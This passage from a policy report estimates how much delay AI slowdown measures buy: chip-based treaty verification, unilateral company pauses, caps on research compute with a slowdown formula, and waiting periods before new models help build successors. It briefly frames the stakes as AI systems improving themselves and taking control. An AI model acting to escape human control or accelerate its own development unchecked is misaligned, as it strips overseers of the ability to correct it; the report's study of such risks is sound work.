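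Scher and colleagues discuss cheating in the most detail. They think a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s is very hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. These are guesses. Small clusters still matter, because if 16 chips need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, 100 need about four months and 1,000 about 12 days. Someone with a hidden room of chips could therefore break the training ban, but the resulting model would be somewhat smaller than DeepSeek-V3 and, without much better algorithms, a long way from superintelligence. So chip inspections can miss small clusters without disaster only as long as the research ban holds.

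On the objection that China would refuse, Scher and colleagues concede that neither the Chinese nor the American government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They expect that leaders who understood the danger would act, and they propose starting with measures to build trust and openness before adding stricter rules. They also point to treaties in which great powers gave up weapons they already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. But warships didn't bring in revenue, whereas AI companies would be giving up the growth that their investors have paid for. The treaties show that rivals can agree to limits they can check, but they are weaker evidence that governments would halt a booming industry.

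### Stopping without a treaty

A single company could stop without waiting for any of this. In the autumn of 2026, people who mostly agree that AI is dangerous argued at length about whether one should.

Scott Alexander wrote an essay against a position he named SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, any company that takes alignment seriously must stop, its like-minded employees should quit, and any country that takes alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect everyone else to keep racing. Alexander prefers a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. In that case, he argues, much of the hope for a good outcome lies with safety-minded people inside the leading companies, and a campaign to make them leave would destroy that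 hope.

Mowshowitz calls this Alexander's strongest point and accepts that a global pause is unlikely, but he disputes the conclusion. He thinks extreme versions of unilateral stopping could do harm. He expects reasonable versions to help even if the race continues, though he isn't certain.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving objects that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In the version Irving defends, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps also its smaller capability experiments. It keeps the staff employed and moves them to alignment and product work. It defines the pause by its own teams and projects, which is much easier than writing a definition for the whole industry, and offers to adapt the definition as others join. If others don't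 pause in response, the company resumes training.

Most of Alexander's objections have little force against a company pausing only its big training runs. The company keeps its careful people and its customers, and if nobody follows, it has lost only the months it waited. But a lot of research would continue, because most research compute goes to other work, and the company could spend the pause improving its methods for the next big run.

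*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later reply in which Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves. He and Irving both want companies to pause but disagree about whether one should go first. Irving thinks it is no easier to get a company to promise a conditional pause than to get it to pause unconditionally. To keep the promise, a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing or would do, and companies seldom do that.

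The same difficulty arises at the end of Irving's pause, when the company has to judge whether the others are following. A rival may promise to pause next quarter, or stop its large runs and continue everything else. Commercial pressure would push the company towards deciding that the pause had failed. Even then, the company would have stopped for some months and learned how its rivals respond, while a company waiting for an agreement might never stop.

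Alexander's alternative to stopping also slows development less than one might expect. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the programmer Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes it as a plan for the good companies to build dangerous AI as fast as they can, work on its safety while they are ahead, and release it just before their rivals catch up. He argues that in practice this is the same as openly racing to dominate. The plan also needs a lead large enough to be useful. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous critic, CA23 (2026), attributes much the same plan to Anthropic and expects its lead to be less than a month when the time comes to use it. If so, the company could pause only very briefly before losing its lead, which would leave very little time for the safety research that was the reason for racing.

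Häggström would have a company stop even if no others followed, because he holds that a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or prevent that. Someone who accepts this could agree with all of Alexander's predictions about the race and still refuse to take part in it.

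## How much delay a cap on research compute buys

A company that halves its research compute won't necessarily take twice as long to build a better model, because its researchers can look for methods that get more out of the remaining chips. The delay depends on how much of the missing compute better methods can make up for, and on how quickly the company buys more chips.

### What a cap can cover

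The narrowest cap limits the operations used to train any one model, as MIRI's draft agreement does. A company would struggle to pass off a huge training run as something else, so this limit is fairly easy to check. But it doesn't cover the experiments and other work that use most research compute.

A cap on all research compute covers those too. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies publish how they divide their compute and then move some of it away from research. Their example company starts with 64% of its compute in research, 19% in serving customers, 4% in safety research and 4% in systems that watch for misuse. These figures are illustrative.

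Someone has to decide which work counts toward the cap. Larsen and Dean would count anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, take a similar approach, because counting harmless work by mistake does less damage than missing work that speeds up progress. They exclude anything that uses very little compute. They point out that the simplest rule, counting everything an AI company does, would leave companies no room for safety research.

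A government can also limit research compute indirectly by requiring companies to reserve a minimum share of their compute for other uses. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published the week after the employees' letter in July, suggests reserving at least 70% for inference and another 25% for safety research that companies must publish. That leaves 5% for making models more capable. Companies could not train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data, because an outside customer could otherwise do their research for them.

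The publication rule exists because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from other research. If a company used its safety allowance to improve its models, it would pay for the work and its rivals would get the results free. The project would start this allowance at about 5%, so that misusing all of it would do little harm, and raise it to 25% once the rules worked. Even then, it expects some of the safety research to improve capabilities, so it counts the 25% as another 5% of research compute, which makes the effective research share about 10%.

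An inference floor of 100% amounts to a complete stop, because every chip would either serve customers or sit idle and nobody could train a frontier model. The project presents this as the simplest option, a temporary measure until the government has rules for resuming. Some progress would continue, since companies could generate training data in advance and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

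The proposal from felipecalerof would set a hard annual cap on each company's research compute. Below the cap, a company would pay a tax that rises with its compute use, and the tax would start at a level of use high enough to spare small developers. A separate limit on single training runs would stop a company from using its whole allowance on one giant model. A company could also earn a higher cap by showing that it could manage the extra progress safely, which would give it a commercial reason to do safety research.

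A cap fixes the amount of research but not its cost to the industry, while a tax fixes the price and lets companies choose the amount. A tax therefore suits harms that grow gradually, such as disruption that people need time to adapt to. For a danger that might appear suddenly at some level of capability, felipecalerof prefers a cap. The tax also weakens over time, because companies will pay more for compute as it becomes more productive.

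*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model of a single lab to show that requiring more safety research delays advances in capability only if the lab takes the compute from its other research rather than from customers. Gan doubts that this delay would reduce the risk much further. In one version of the model, catastrophe is 75% likely at full speed. Taking safety compute from customers, mostly early on, lowers this to 51%, and the best rule tested that also takes compute from other research lowers it by less than one more percentage point.

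That is a serious argument for funding safety research without slowing anything down. However, Gan's regulator sets a deadline for every capability milestone, which rules out the slowdown of many years that Lifland and the AI Futures Project want. The result also depends on extra safety research being very productive, which is one of the main points of disagreement.

### From fewer chips to slower progress

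The most detailed public estimates of a cap's effect come from the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project uses for its forecasts. A version adapted to sudden compute cuts gives a simple formula for the slowdown factor.

Suppose that a model's capability depends on its effective compute. This is the number of operations that went into training it, with each operation counted at the efficiency of the methods in use when the company spent it. If a company trains with T operations a year and its software has efficiency S, its effective compute grows by T × S a year. Call the total so far A. The rate of progress is the yearly growth as a proportion of that total:

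rate of progress = T × S ÷ A

Each operation counts at the efficiency of the time when it was run. Other models multiply all the operations a company has ever run by today's efficiency. This works well enough while compute grows smoothly, but it understates the effect of a sudden cut, as if new methods also improved the models that the company trained years ago. Dividing the accumulated total by ten would overstate the effect, since a company that loses chips still has its best model.

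Software improves faster when a company puts in more research effort, but each improvement is harder than the last:

growth rate of software = research effort ÷ S^f

The number f measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If f is 1, software that is twice as good needs twice the research effort to keep improving at the same rate. A company that cuts its research compute k-fold divides its research effort by k^e, where e measures how strongly effort depends on compute. If e is 0.4, a tenfold cut divides effort by only about 2.5, perhaps because a company short of chips drops its least promising experiments first.

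Now suppose two companies are level, one has its research compute cut k-fold for both training and experiments, and both companies' compute then stays fixed. At first, the capped company progresses k times more slowly, because it trains with the same software on 1/k of the compute. Its speed then partly recovers, because its software is still improving faster than its models and each month of training adds proportionally more than the month before. Eventually its models and software improve at the same rate. The uncapped company also reaches this balance, but at a higher rate.

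Let N be the slowdown factor, the ratio of the uncapped company's rate of progress to the capped company's when each reaches the same capability A. The capped company trains with k times fewer operations, so by the first equation its software must be k/N times as good as the uncapped company's to reach A.

By the second equation, two things slow down its software. It has k^e times less research effort, and its better software is harder to improve, by a factor of (k/N)^f. So:

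N = k^e × (k/N)^f

Multiplying both sides by N^f and solving gives:

N = k^((e+f)/(1+f))

If e = 0.4 and f = 1.7, for example, the exponent is 2.1 ÷ 2.7, or about 0.78, and a tenfold cut in compute slows progress about sixfold. When the capped company reaches a given capability, its software is about 1.7 times as good as the uncapped company's was at that capability, which makes up for part of the missing compute.

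If f is zero, ideas never get harder to find, so the capped company loses nothing by having to push its software further. The slowdown is then just the loss of research effort, k^e, or about 2.5 for a tenfold cut. If f is extremely large, software hardly improves, so capability has to come from training compute and a tenfold cut causes a tenfold slowdown. The slowdown is also tenfold if e is 1, whatever f is.

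In simulations with the adapted AI Futures Model, a tenfold cut produces a median slowdown of about 6×, with an 80% chance of a slowdown between 3.5× and 8×. If e is 0.4, that range corresponds to f between about 0.3 and 5. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today. The value of e comes from a poll of AI researchers, which is weak evidence about a cut as large as tenfold. If the cut came two years before AI could fully automate coding, the median would be closer to 5×.

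The model treats training as one continuous run, but companies sometimes start a new model from scratch, which would be especially slow for a company with few chips. This suggests the true slowdown is somewhat larger than the model estimates. But it could be smaller, since felipecalerof points out that companies also benefit from published research and from each other's ideas, and a cap on one company would not reduce those.

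With the same illustrative numbers, a company that starts with 64% of its compute in research would slow down as follows:

| Research share after the cap | Size of the cut | Slowdown factor | Time to make six months' progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3-fold | 1.2 | 7 months |
| 30% | 2.1-fold | 1.8 | 11 months |
| 15% | 4.3-fold | 3.1 | about 18 months |
| 10% | 6.4-fold | 4.2 | 25 months |
| 5% | 12.8-fold | 7.3 | 44 months |
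| 0% | Complete stop | No limit | Never |

Each halving of research compute multiplies the time needed for a given amount of progress by about 1.7. There is no threshold at which a cap starts to work, and a stop is the end of the scale. The uncertainty in the simulations applies to each row. With a 15% cap, the slowdown ranges from roughly 2.2× to 3.7×, so six months of progress would take between 13 and 22 months.

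Cheating matters more under a tighter cap. If a company under a 15% cap secretly uses another 5% of its compute for research, the slowdown falls from 3.1× to 2.5×. Under a 5% cap, the same amount of cheating reduces it from 7.3× to 4.2×. An auditor who can measure hidden research only to within a few percentage points could therefore enforce a mild cap fairly well but a severe one poorly.

### Limits on single training runs

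An old worry about limiting single training runs is that people would think AI development had paused while it continued at, say, 95% of its former speed. That figure is about right for a short delay. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's modelling, starting one pretraining run (the first and usually largest stage of training) six weeks late while research continues delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, but even a week would be short compared with the six-week postponement.

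A tight limit that lasts for years would do much more. Suppose a rule held a company's training compute to a tenth of what it would otherwise use but left its experiments alone. The formula covers this case with e set to zero, since research effort doesn't fall. With f at 1.7, progress would still be about 4.3× slower once its rate settled. The company could move the freed chips to experiments, but if final runs take only a tenth of research compute, this would add about a tenth to its experiments and hardly change the result. Better software can't fully replace training compute if software keeps getting harder to improve.

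The effect of a limit on training runs depends mostly on how far it is below what companies plan to do. The 2023 letter asked for no training beyond the level of GPT-4, which allowed companies to repeat the largest run anyone was known to have done. A limit like that restricts nobody at first, then restricts companies more each year as the runs they would otherwise do get larger. But better software lets companies get more from a run of the permitted size.

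A limit on large training runs may also slow research indirectly, since some methods work only on large models. According to felipecalerof, no amount of experimenting with models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have made today's step-by-step reasoning work. This is a reason to combine the limit with a wider cap on research compute, as felipecalerof proposes. Another reason is that the wider cap is harder to enforce alone, because a company can mislabel a thousand small experiments more easily than one very large run.

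### A 15% cap from January 2027

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They call the estimate rough, and say they published the proposal quickly and aren't confident in its details.

The worked example shows how such a figure could arise. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's median forecast for AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is July 2027, six months after the cap would begin. A slowdown factor of 3.1 would stretch those six months to about eighteen and move the milestone to the middle of 2028.

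The agreement suggests the arithmetic is right, but it isn't independent evidence, because the formula and the forecast come from the same group's way of modelling progress. Nobody outside the group has yet produced a comparable estimate for this cap. The slowdown also depends on the 64% starting point. A company that used only 45% of its compute for research would need to cut that share threefold to reach 15%, and would slow down by about 2.4× instead of 3.1×.

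The forecast for an uncapped company is at least as uncertain as the effect of the cap. Ronbodkin adapted the AI Futures Project's model so that AI improves more slowly at judging whether a result that looks good in tests will be valuable in practice. That one change moves the same milestone from June 2027 to February 2029. If the later date is right, a cap beginning in January 2027 would slow two years of ordinary progress before the dangerous period, and a government might do better to start it later.

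Larsen and Dean, who designed the cap, think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, such as Plan S, and don't present the cap as a substitute for a longer halt.

### Why a cap on the share wears off

The slowdown formula assumes that both companies' compute stays fixed after the cut. But AI companies are buying chips very quickly, so if a cap limits only the share of compute used for research, the amount used for research soon grows back.

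Suppose a company's compute doubles every year, and in January 2027 a cap cuts the share it spends on research from 64% to 15%. By early 2029, that 15% will amount to as much research compute as the company had just before the cap. It will also have better models and methods than it had then, because its research never stopped. From then on, it will be less than about two years behind where it would have been without the cap.

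So a 15% cap can't delay this company by more than about two years, assuming only that more chips and better models don't slow progress, and that the company keeps its researchers and keeps buying chips at the same rate. This limit holds for any values of e and f, and however much research AI agents do.

The limit on the delay is shorter if chips grow faster:

| Growth in the company's chips | Longest delay from a 15% cap |
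|---|---|
| 2× a year | 2.1 years |
| 2.2× a year | 1.8 years |
| 2.8× a year | 1.4 years |
| 4× a year | 1.0 year |

The middle rows match published growth rates. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute has been growing about 2.2-fold a year. Ronbodkin uses a projection of about 180% growth a year, or 2.8-fold. The last row is the growth rate of Anthropic's spending on compute. If its research compute grew that fast, Larsen and Dean's one-year delay would be about the most a 15% cap could achieve.

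At 2.8-fold growth, a government would have to cap research at about 8% of compute or less to get a two-year delay. A five-year delay would require a cap below 0.4%, which is close to a complete stop. So a fixed cap on research's share of compute can't deliver the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks safety requires, unless companies buy chips more slowly.

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in the size of a computing cluster adds about a year to the time it takes to build. On the trend alone, a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but these longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. Slower growth would make a share cap last longer, and it would also slow uncapped companies, which would make a cap less urgent.

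An absolute cap doesn't have this problem, but it becomes more restrictive over time. With 2.8-fold growth, after two years a company still held to the research compute it started with under the cap in January 2027 would have 33 times less than it would otherwise have used. A rule that severe is harder to maintain, and companies would have more and more to gain from breaking it. The government could also let the cap rise at a rate it chooses, as felipecalerof suggests, which avoids both the automatic loosening and the sudden release when somebody eventually lifts a fixed cap.

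The AI Futures Project would have the government measure how fast capabilities were advancing and adjust the compute shares to match. The project acknowledges another weakness of a constant share: most of the extra time comes early, while models are still relatively weak. It would prefer more of the time later, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with safety research. Tightening the cap as capabilities rise would help, but a government would have to do this just as the commercial rewards for research were growing.

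### Can better AI make up for missing chips?

These estimates all leave open how much research would speed up if AI researchers became more capable while the number of chips stayed fixed. If it wouldn't speed up, the forecast would be very different.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies the time horizon of AI agents, a measure that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses to track them. An agent's time horizon is how long a person takes to do software tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's research compute grew at a steady rate over a similar period.

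Whitfill and colleagues assume, as in the formula above, that capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and that better algorithms get harder to find. But in their main model, research effort comes entirely from the compute used for experiments. It follows that time horizons grow in proportion to the growth of compute, so if research compute grows half as fast, time horizons do too.

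Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of their model against two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. Their model predicts a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales, and the data fitted one fairly well across about four orders of magnitude of compute. They don't consider this decisive, because they had only two families and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. The test also provides little evidence about research effort, because algorithms don't vary within a family.

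One forecast used OpenAI's own projections, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. AI that could complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that could complete them 80% of the time would be delayed by seven years. Both delays would come from an ordinary slowdown in spending, without a cap.

On this model, a cap on the share of compute used for research lowers research compute once and then lets it grow as before. Progress eventually returns to its old speed, with a permanent lag equal to the longest delay in the table above. To halve the speed permanently, a government would have to halve the growth rate, which would mean letting research compute rise about 1.7-fold a year instead of the current 2.8-fold. An absolute cap would gradually slow progress almost to a stop, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research effort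 could not rise.

In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, better AI can make research more productive even with a fixed number of chips, because an AI with better judgement about which experiments to run can learn more from each one. If this effect is strong enough, AI can speed up its own development without new chips, and even an absolute cap would only slow the process. Whitfill and colleagues rule out this kind of self-acceleration by assumption, and say their model would stop being accurate once it began.

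*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) identifies two conditions for an intelligence explosion: AI labour must be able to substitute for compute in research, and AI must improve itself faster than new ideas get harder to find. If research instead needs both researchers and chips, as baking needs both a cook and an oven, a shortage of chips eventually limits progress however good the researchers are.

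Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard economic formula to estimate this bottleneck's effect. Under one plausible setting, in which labour and compute are moderately complementary, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers using today's chips would make software progress only about 30 times faster, which is still extremely fast. A bottleneck of that strength would leave a need for a cap and make the cap more effective, because each chip a company gave up would slow its research more.

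How easily researchers can substitute for chips determines e in the slowdown formula. As AI researchers become plentiful, e should rise towards 1 if research still needs chips, and fall towards zero if good researchers can manage without them. With f at 1.7, the slowdown from a 15% cap would be 4.3× in the first case and 2.5× in the second. The range is narrow because companies need chips to train models even when their researchers need few for experiments.

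The value of f matters more. If ideas barely get harder, with f at 0.3, and AI researchers don't need experiments, a 15% cap would slow progress by only about 1.4×. A compute cap is therefore weakest in the situation its supporters fear most, because those are also the conditions in which AI could most easily accelerate its own development.

Some evidence suggests that chips still matter a good deal. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that more productive researchers would have given Anthropic a reason to buy more research compute, and that the extra chips caused part of the acceleration. After accounting for this compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share at less than half and concludes that the evidence favours restricting research compute.

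Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. The compute exponent is close to the illustrative value of 0.4 for e, and using it would raise the slowdown caused by a 15% cap only slightly, to 3.2×. Both Tadepalli's account and METR's are hard to reconcile with a model in which AI researchers add nothing, although neither shows what would happen if AI did nearly all the work.

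The AI Futures Project expects a waiting period to have more effect when AI is quickly speeding up its own development. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, elifland and romeo would use both, since a cap slows progress immediately and a waiting period has more effect in the longer term.

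## How much delay longer gaps between models buy

A compute cap limits a company's chips but lets it use its newest model in research as soon as the model is ready. A company can also slow down by waiting before it lets a new model help build the next one, or by starting the next training run later. Anthropic announced both measures on 30 November 2026, with a 14-day wait for each new frontier model and a postponement of at least six weeks for one training run. The 14-day wait probably causes more delay overall, because it applies to every new model.

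### The proposed waits

Under Anthropic's rule, the company won't use a model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making later models more capable during the first 14 days after training. Safety and security teams may use it from the start, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Parekh adds that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments and not permanent commitments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

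Amodei wants the law to require more, with an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days that an agency could extend substantially. The legal requirement would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away.

In July, the AI Futures Project suggested a much stricter rule, under which only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier could do or assist with AI research. In December 2026, that would mean models from March or earlier. Amodei's wait would let a company keep using every model it already uses, but the nine-month rule would bar some of them from AI research on the first day. That could be a large loss, given how fast models have been improving.

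A government could also set the limit by capability. elifland and romeo distinguish between a lag and a freeze. A lag keeps the models used in research a fixed number of months behind the newest, so the permitted models improve as new ones are developed. A freeze bars any model above a chosen capability level from AI research. AI's contribution to research then stops growing, and progress continues at whatever speed people and the permitted models can sustain.

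### Why a 60-day wait costs less than 60 days

Suppose a company's current model makes its research three times as fast as people could manage alone. The company finishes a new model that would make research four times as fast, and a 60-day wait begins.

Nothing changes for the researchers that day. They keep the older model, and the company's chips keep running experiments. In 60 days they get through as much work as people alone would do in 180. With the new model they would have done 240 days' worth. Once the wait ends, the new model makes up the missing 60 days' worth in 15 days, so a 60-day wait has put the company 15 days behind. In general:

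delay from one wait = wait × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed)

During a waiting period, a company loses only the extra speed that the new model would have added to its research, but that extra speed drives recursive self-improvement. Under a 60-day rule, no model can speed up work on its successor until 60 days after its own training, so the cycle can repeat at most six times a year, however fast research becomes.

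Delays from successive waits add up. Suppose a series of new models eventually makes research ten times as fast as it was when the rule began. If the whole gain comes in one jump, the company waits once and loses nine-tenths of the wait. If it comes in 24 improvements of about 10% each, every improvement costs about a eleventh of the wait, and together they cost about 2.2 times the wait. With ever smaller steps, the total approaches a limit:

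longest total delay = wait × ln(R)

R is the factor by which better models have sped up research since the rule began, and ln is the natural logarithm. For a tenfold gain, ln(R) is about 2.3. When improvements come so quickly that their waits overlap, the total delay is smaller than this limit, because a company can't lose more than all of its speed at once.

The limit doesn't depend on a forecast of when AI will reach a given level, and it is a quick way to check what a proposal could achieve. If better models make research ten times as fast, a 60-day wait can't delay progress by more than about four and a half months. Delaying progress by a year would take a wait of more than five months.

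All of this assumes that an older model can do the same work as the new one, only more slowly. If a new model could do something that no earlier model or person could do, a waiting period would delay that work by the full length of the wait.

By the same arithmetic, a waiting period matters more later on. When models do little to speed up the development of later ones, the rule barely affects a company. As progress accelerates, the model that researchers may use falls further behind the newest one in capability, even though the gap in days stays the same. Patel (2026) makes this point in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* about the gap between the models companies use internally and the ones they sell, and it applies equally to a waiting period.

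For the same reason, the AI Futures Project thinks people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept such a rule. If the doubters are right, the rule will slow companies very little. If better models never double the speed of research, a 60-day wait will cause a delay of at most about six weeks.

Evidence on how much AI speeds up research today is mixed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it has historically, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI alone makes research about 1.7 times as fast. With Tadepalli's lower share, the figure is below about 1.4. In that case, a waiting period would cause less delay now, because it withholds only the speedup the next model would add.

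### The modelled delays

The published estimates all come from the AI Futures Model, which Lifland ran separately from Gould and Bostock. Lifland measures the delay until AI matches the best human researchers at AI research and can fully automate it, and the delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock measure the delay until superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
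|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delay to full automation of AI research is about as long as the wait, or somewhat shorter if the wait is 90 days. The delay is nearly twice the wait for white-collar work and a little more than twice the wait for superintelligence. By the logarithmic rule, better models must make research at least 2.7 times as fast for the delay to equal the wait, and at least 7.4 times as fast for it to be twice the wait. Those speedups are modest for AI that has taken over its own development, so the modelled delays are at least plausible.

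Each extra day of waiting adds slightly less delay, because a longer wait overlaps with more of the improvements that come after it. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 times its own length and a 60-day wait by 2.1 times.

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and they depend on an assumption that favors a longer delay. In the 60-to-90-day case, the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, not only to the models with significantly greater capabilities that Amodei mentions. If a company had to wait only when research speed was about to double, each doubling would be delayed by half the length of the wait. If the rule applied to every small improvement, each doubling would be delayed by up to 0.69 times the length of the wait.

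The estimates also share a baseline, because Lifland and colleagues all think that AI capable of replacing a company's human researchers will probably arrive during 2027 unless people deliberately slow development a lot. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would move the AI Futures Project's median date for the second milestone from July 2027 to the last quarter of the year.

A later baseline would change the delay from a waiting period less than the delay from a compute cap. A cap stretches whatever time remains, so it adds more delay if two years remain than if six months do. The delay from a waiting period depends mainly on how much faster research becomes by the end. If ronbodkin is right that the milestone is more likely to come in February 2029, a 60-day wait would still add a few months at most to a timeline of more than two years.

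Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals, even the 90-day version, would fall well short of the extra year or two he hoped for in September. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that their proposed cap would delay development by about a year. Lifland says Anthropic's 14 days are useful as practice.

Nobody outside the AI Futures Project has published an estimate from a different model. Gould and Bostock's agreement with Lifland confirms that the model behaves consistently, but it is much weaker evidence that the model is right.

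### Six generations of 14 days

Häggström reached his figure of 84 days without a formal model. He supposed that once AI begins improving itself, Anthropic would train six more generations of Claude before losing the ability to stop its AI from taking control, and he multiplied those six generations by a 14-day wait.

The sum assumes that no progress happens during each wait (an old speed of zero in the formula above) and that nothing builds up to speed progress afterwards. If the older model instead did three-quarters as much research as the new one would, each 14-day wait would delay progress by 3.5 days, and six waits would delay it by 21. Gould and Bostock's 37-day delay to superintelligence lies between those 21 days and the 84 days of six full waits.

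Häggström deliberately made assumptions generous to Anthropic, to show that its offer is inadequate even on favourable terms, and he says that six generations may be a gross overestimate. The modelling strengthens his complaint, because it more than halves the time he thought Anthropic was offering. It also suggests that the number of generations matters less than he assumed. By his calculation, three generations would give half as much time as six, but in the model, two companies that end up with equally fast research lose roughly similar amounts of time, unless one of them gets there in only a few big jumps.

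### Starting the next training run later

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. In a statement reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident prompted the decision. If Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer.

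Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland's median estimate of the delay to dangerous capabilities is two to three days. Both could be right, since customers may get the next model weeks later while the research that leads to more dangerous models hardly slows.

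A rough example shows why a six-week wait delays a model by less than six weeks. Suppose a training run that would have taken 90 days starts 42 days late. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by about two-thirds a year, on Scher and colleagues' figure, so the later run needs about 12% less compute. Suppose also that the company's stock of chips grows 2.2-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI, and that the run gets a proportional share of the new ones. The run then takes about 72 days, and the model arrives about 24 days late instead of 42.

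Those 24 days work like a waiting period, because researchers carry on with the models they have. If current models make research 1.7 times as fast as people alone and the next would make it twice as fast, getting the next model 24 days late sets the company back by less than four days. The inputs are illustrative, so the closeness of this result to Lifland's is partly luck. But the example shows how a company can recover most of a postponement without doing anything unusual.

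A developer could recover still more of the lost time by running experiments on the chips reserved for the postponed run. Its engineers can also keep improving existing models after pretraining, without a new run.

Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low, probably because the model treats training as continuous. In practice, engineers spend months improving the base that a new pretraining run produces, so postponing the run also delays everything they build on that base. The delay would also matter much more if the postponed run were the one that reached a dangerous level. In the example above, that level would then arrive about 24 days late.

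A postponement also happens only once. If Anthropic starts every later run six weeks behind its old schedule, the total delay is still six weeks. To increase the delay, it would have to lengthen the gap again with each model. A waiting period adds a short delay to every generation, which is why Lifland expects 14 days, kept up while AI speeds up its own development, to achieve more than a single six-week delay.

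These estimates leave out some of what Anthropic did during the postponement. According to Parekh, the company moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. Having fewer people on capabilities could slow research more than the late start does. The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

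A law could delay every training run by forbidding companies to train their next model until they have finished testing the last. annawang (2026) considers this in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* and rejects it, because each submission for testing would stop a company's training and so give it a reason to submit fewer versions of a model. Better algorithms would also accumulate during the pause, and the next run would use them all at once.

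### When is a model new?

A waiting period needs a starting date, and a model doesn't have an obvious one. Companies save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training. They may use one checkpoint in research while they train it further, then replace it with a better one a few weeks later. If the waiting period starts at the first checkpoint, a company can save a weak early version, wait out the period and then use a much stronger one. If it starts only when training ends, it may never start for a company that never stops training.

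Annawang's solution is to give every checkpoint its own waiting period. The company would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the checkpoint's exact contents. For a fixed number of days after that, the company could use the checkpoint internally only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear when many agents work together or one agent works on a long task.

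Under this rule, a company that saves a checkpoint every week could always use one slightly older than the waiting period. The rule would work as the continuous lag in Lifland's modelling, and would produce close to the longest delay possible for a given waiting period. Training could continue throughout, because training the same checkpoint further would not count as using it.

The rule also has to say which models are important enough to cover. Under Amodei's test of significantly greater capabilities, a company could make ten small improvements, none of them significant, and never wait if inspectors compared each model only with the one before. Annawang would compare each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so small improvements would eventually add up to a covered model. Once any checkpoint in a family was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its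 wait, the whole family would be covered. Models below a minimum capability would be exempt, and a company that wrongly claimed an exemption would be penalized.

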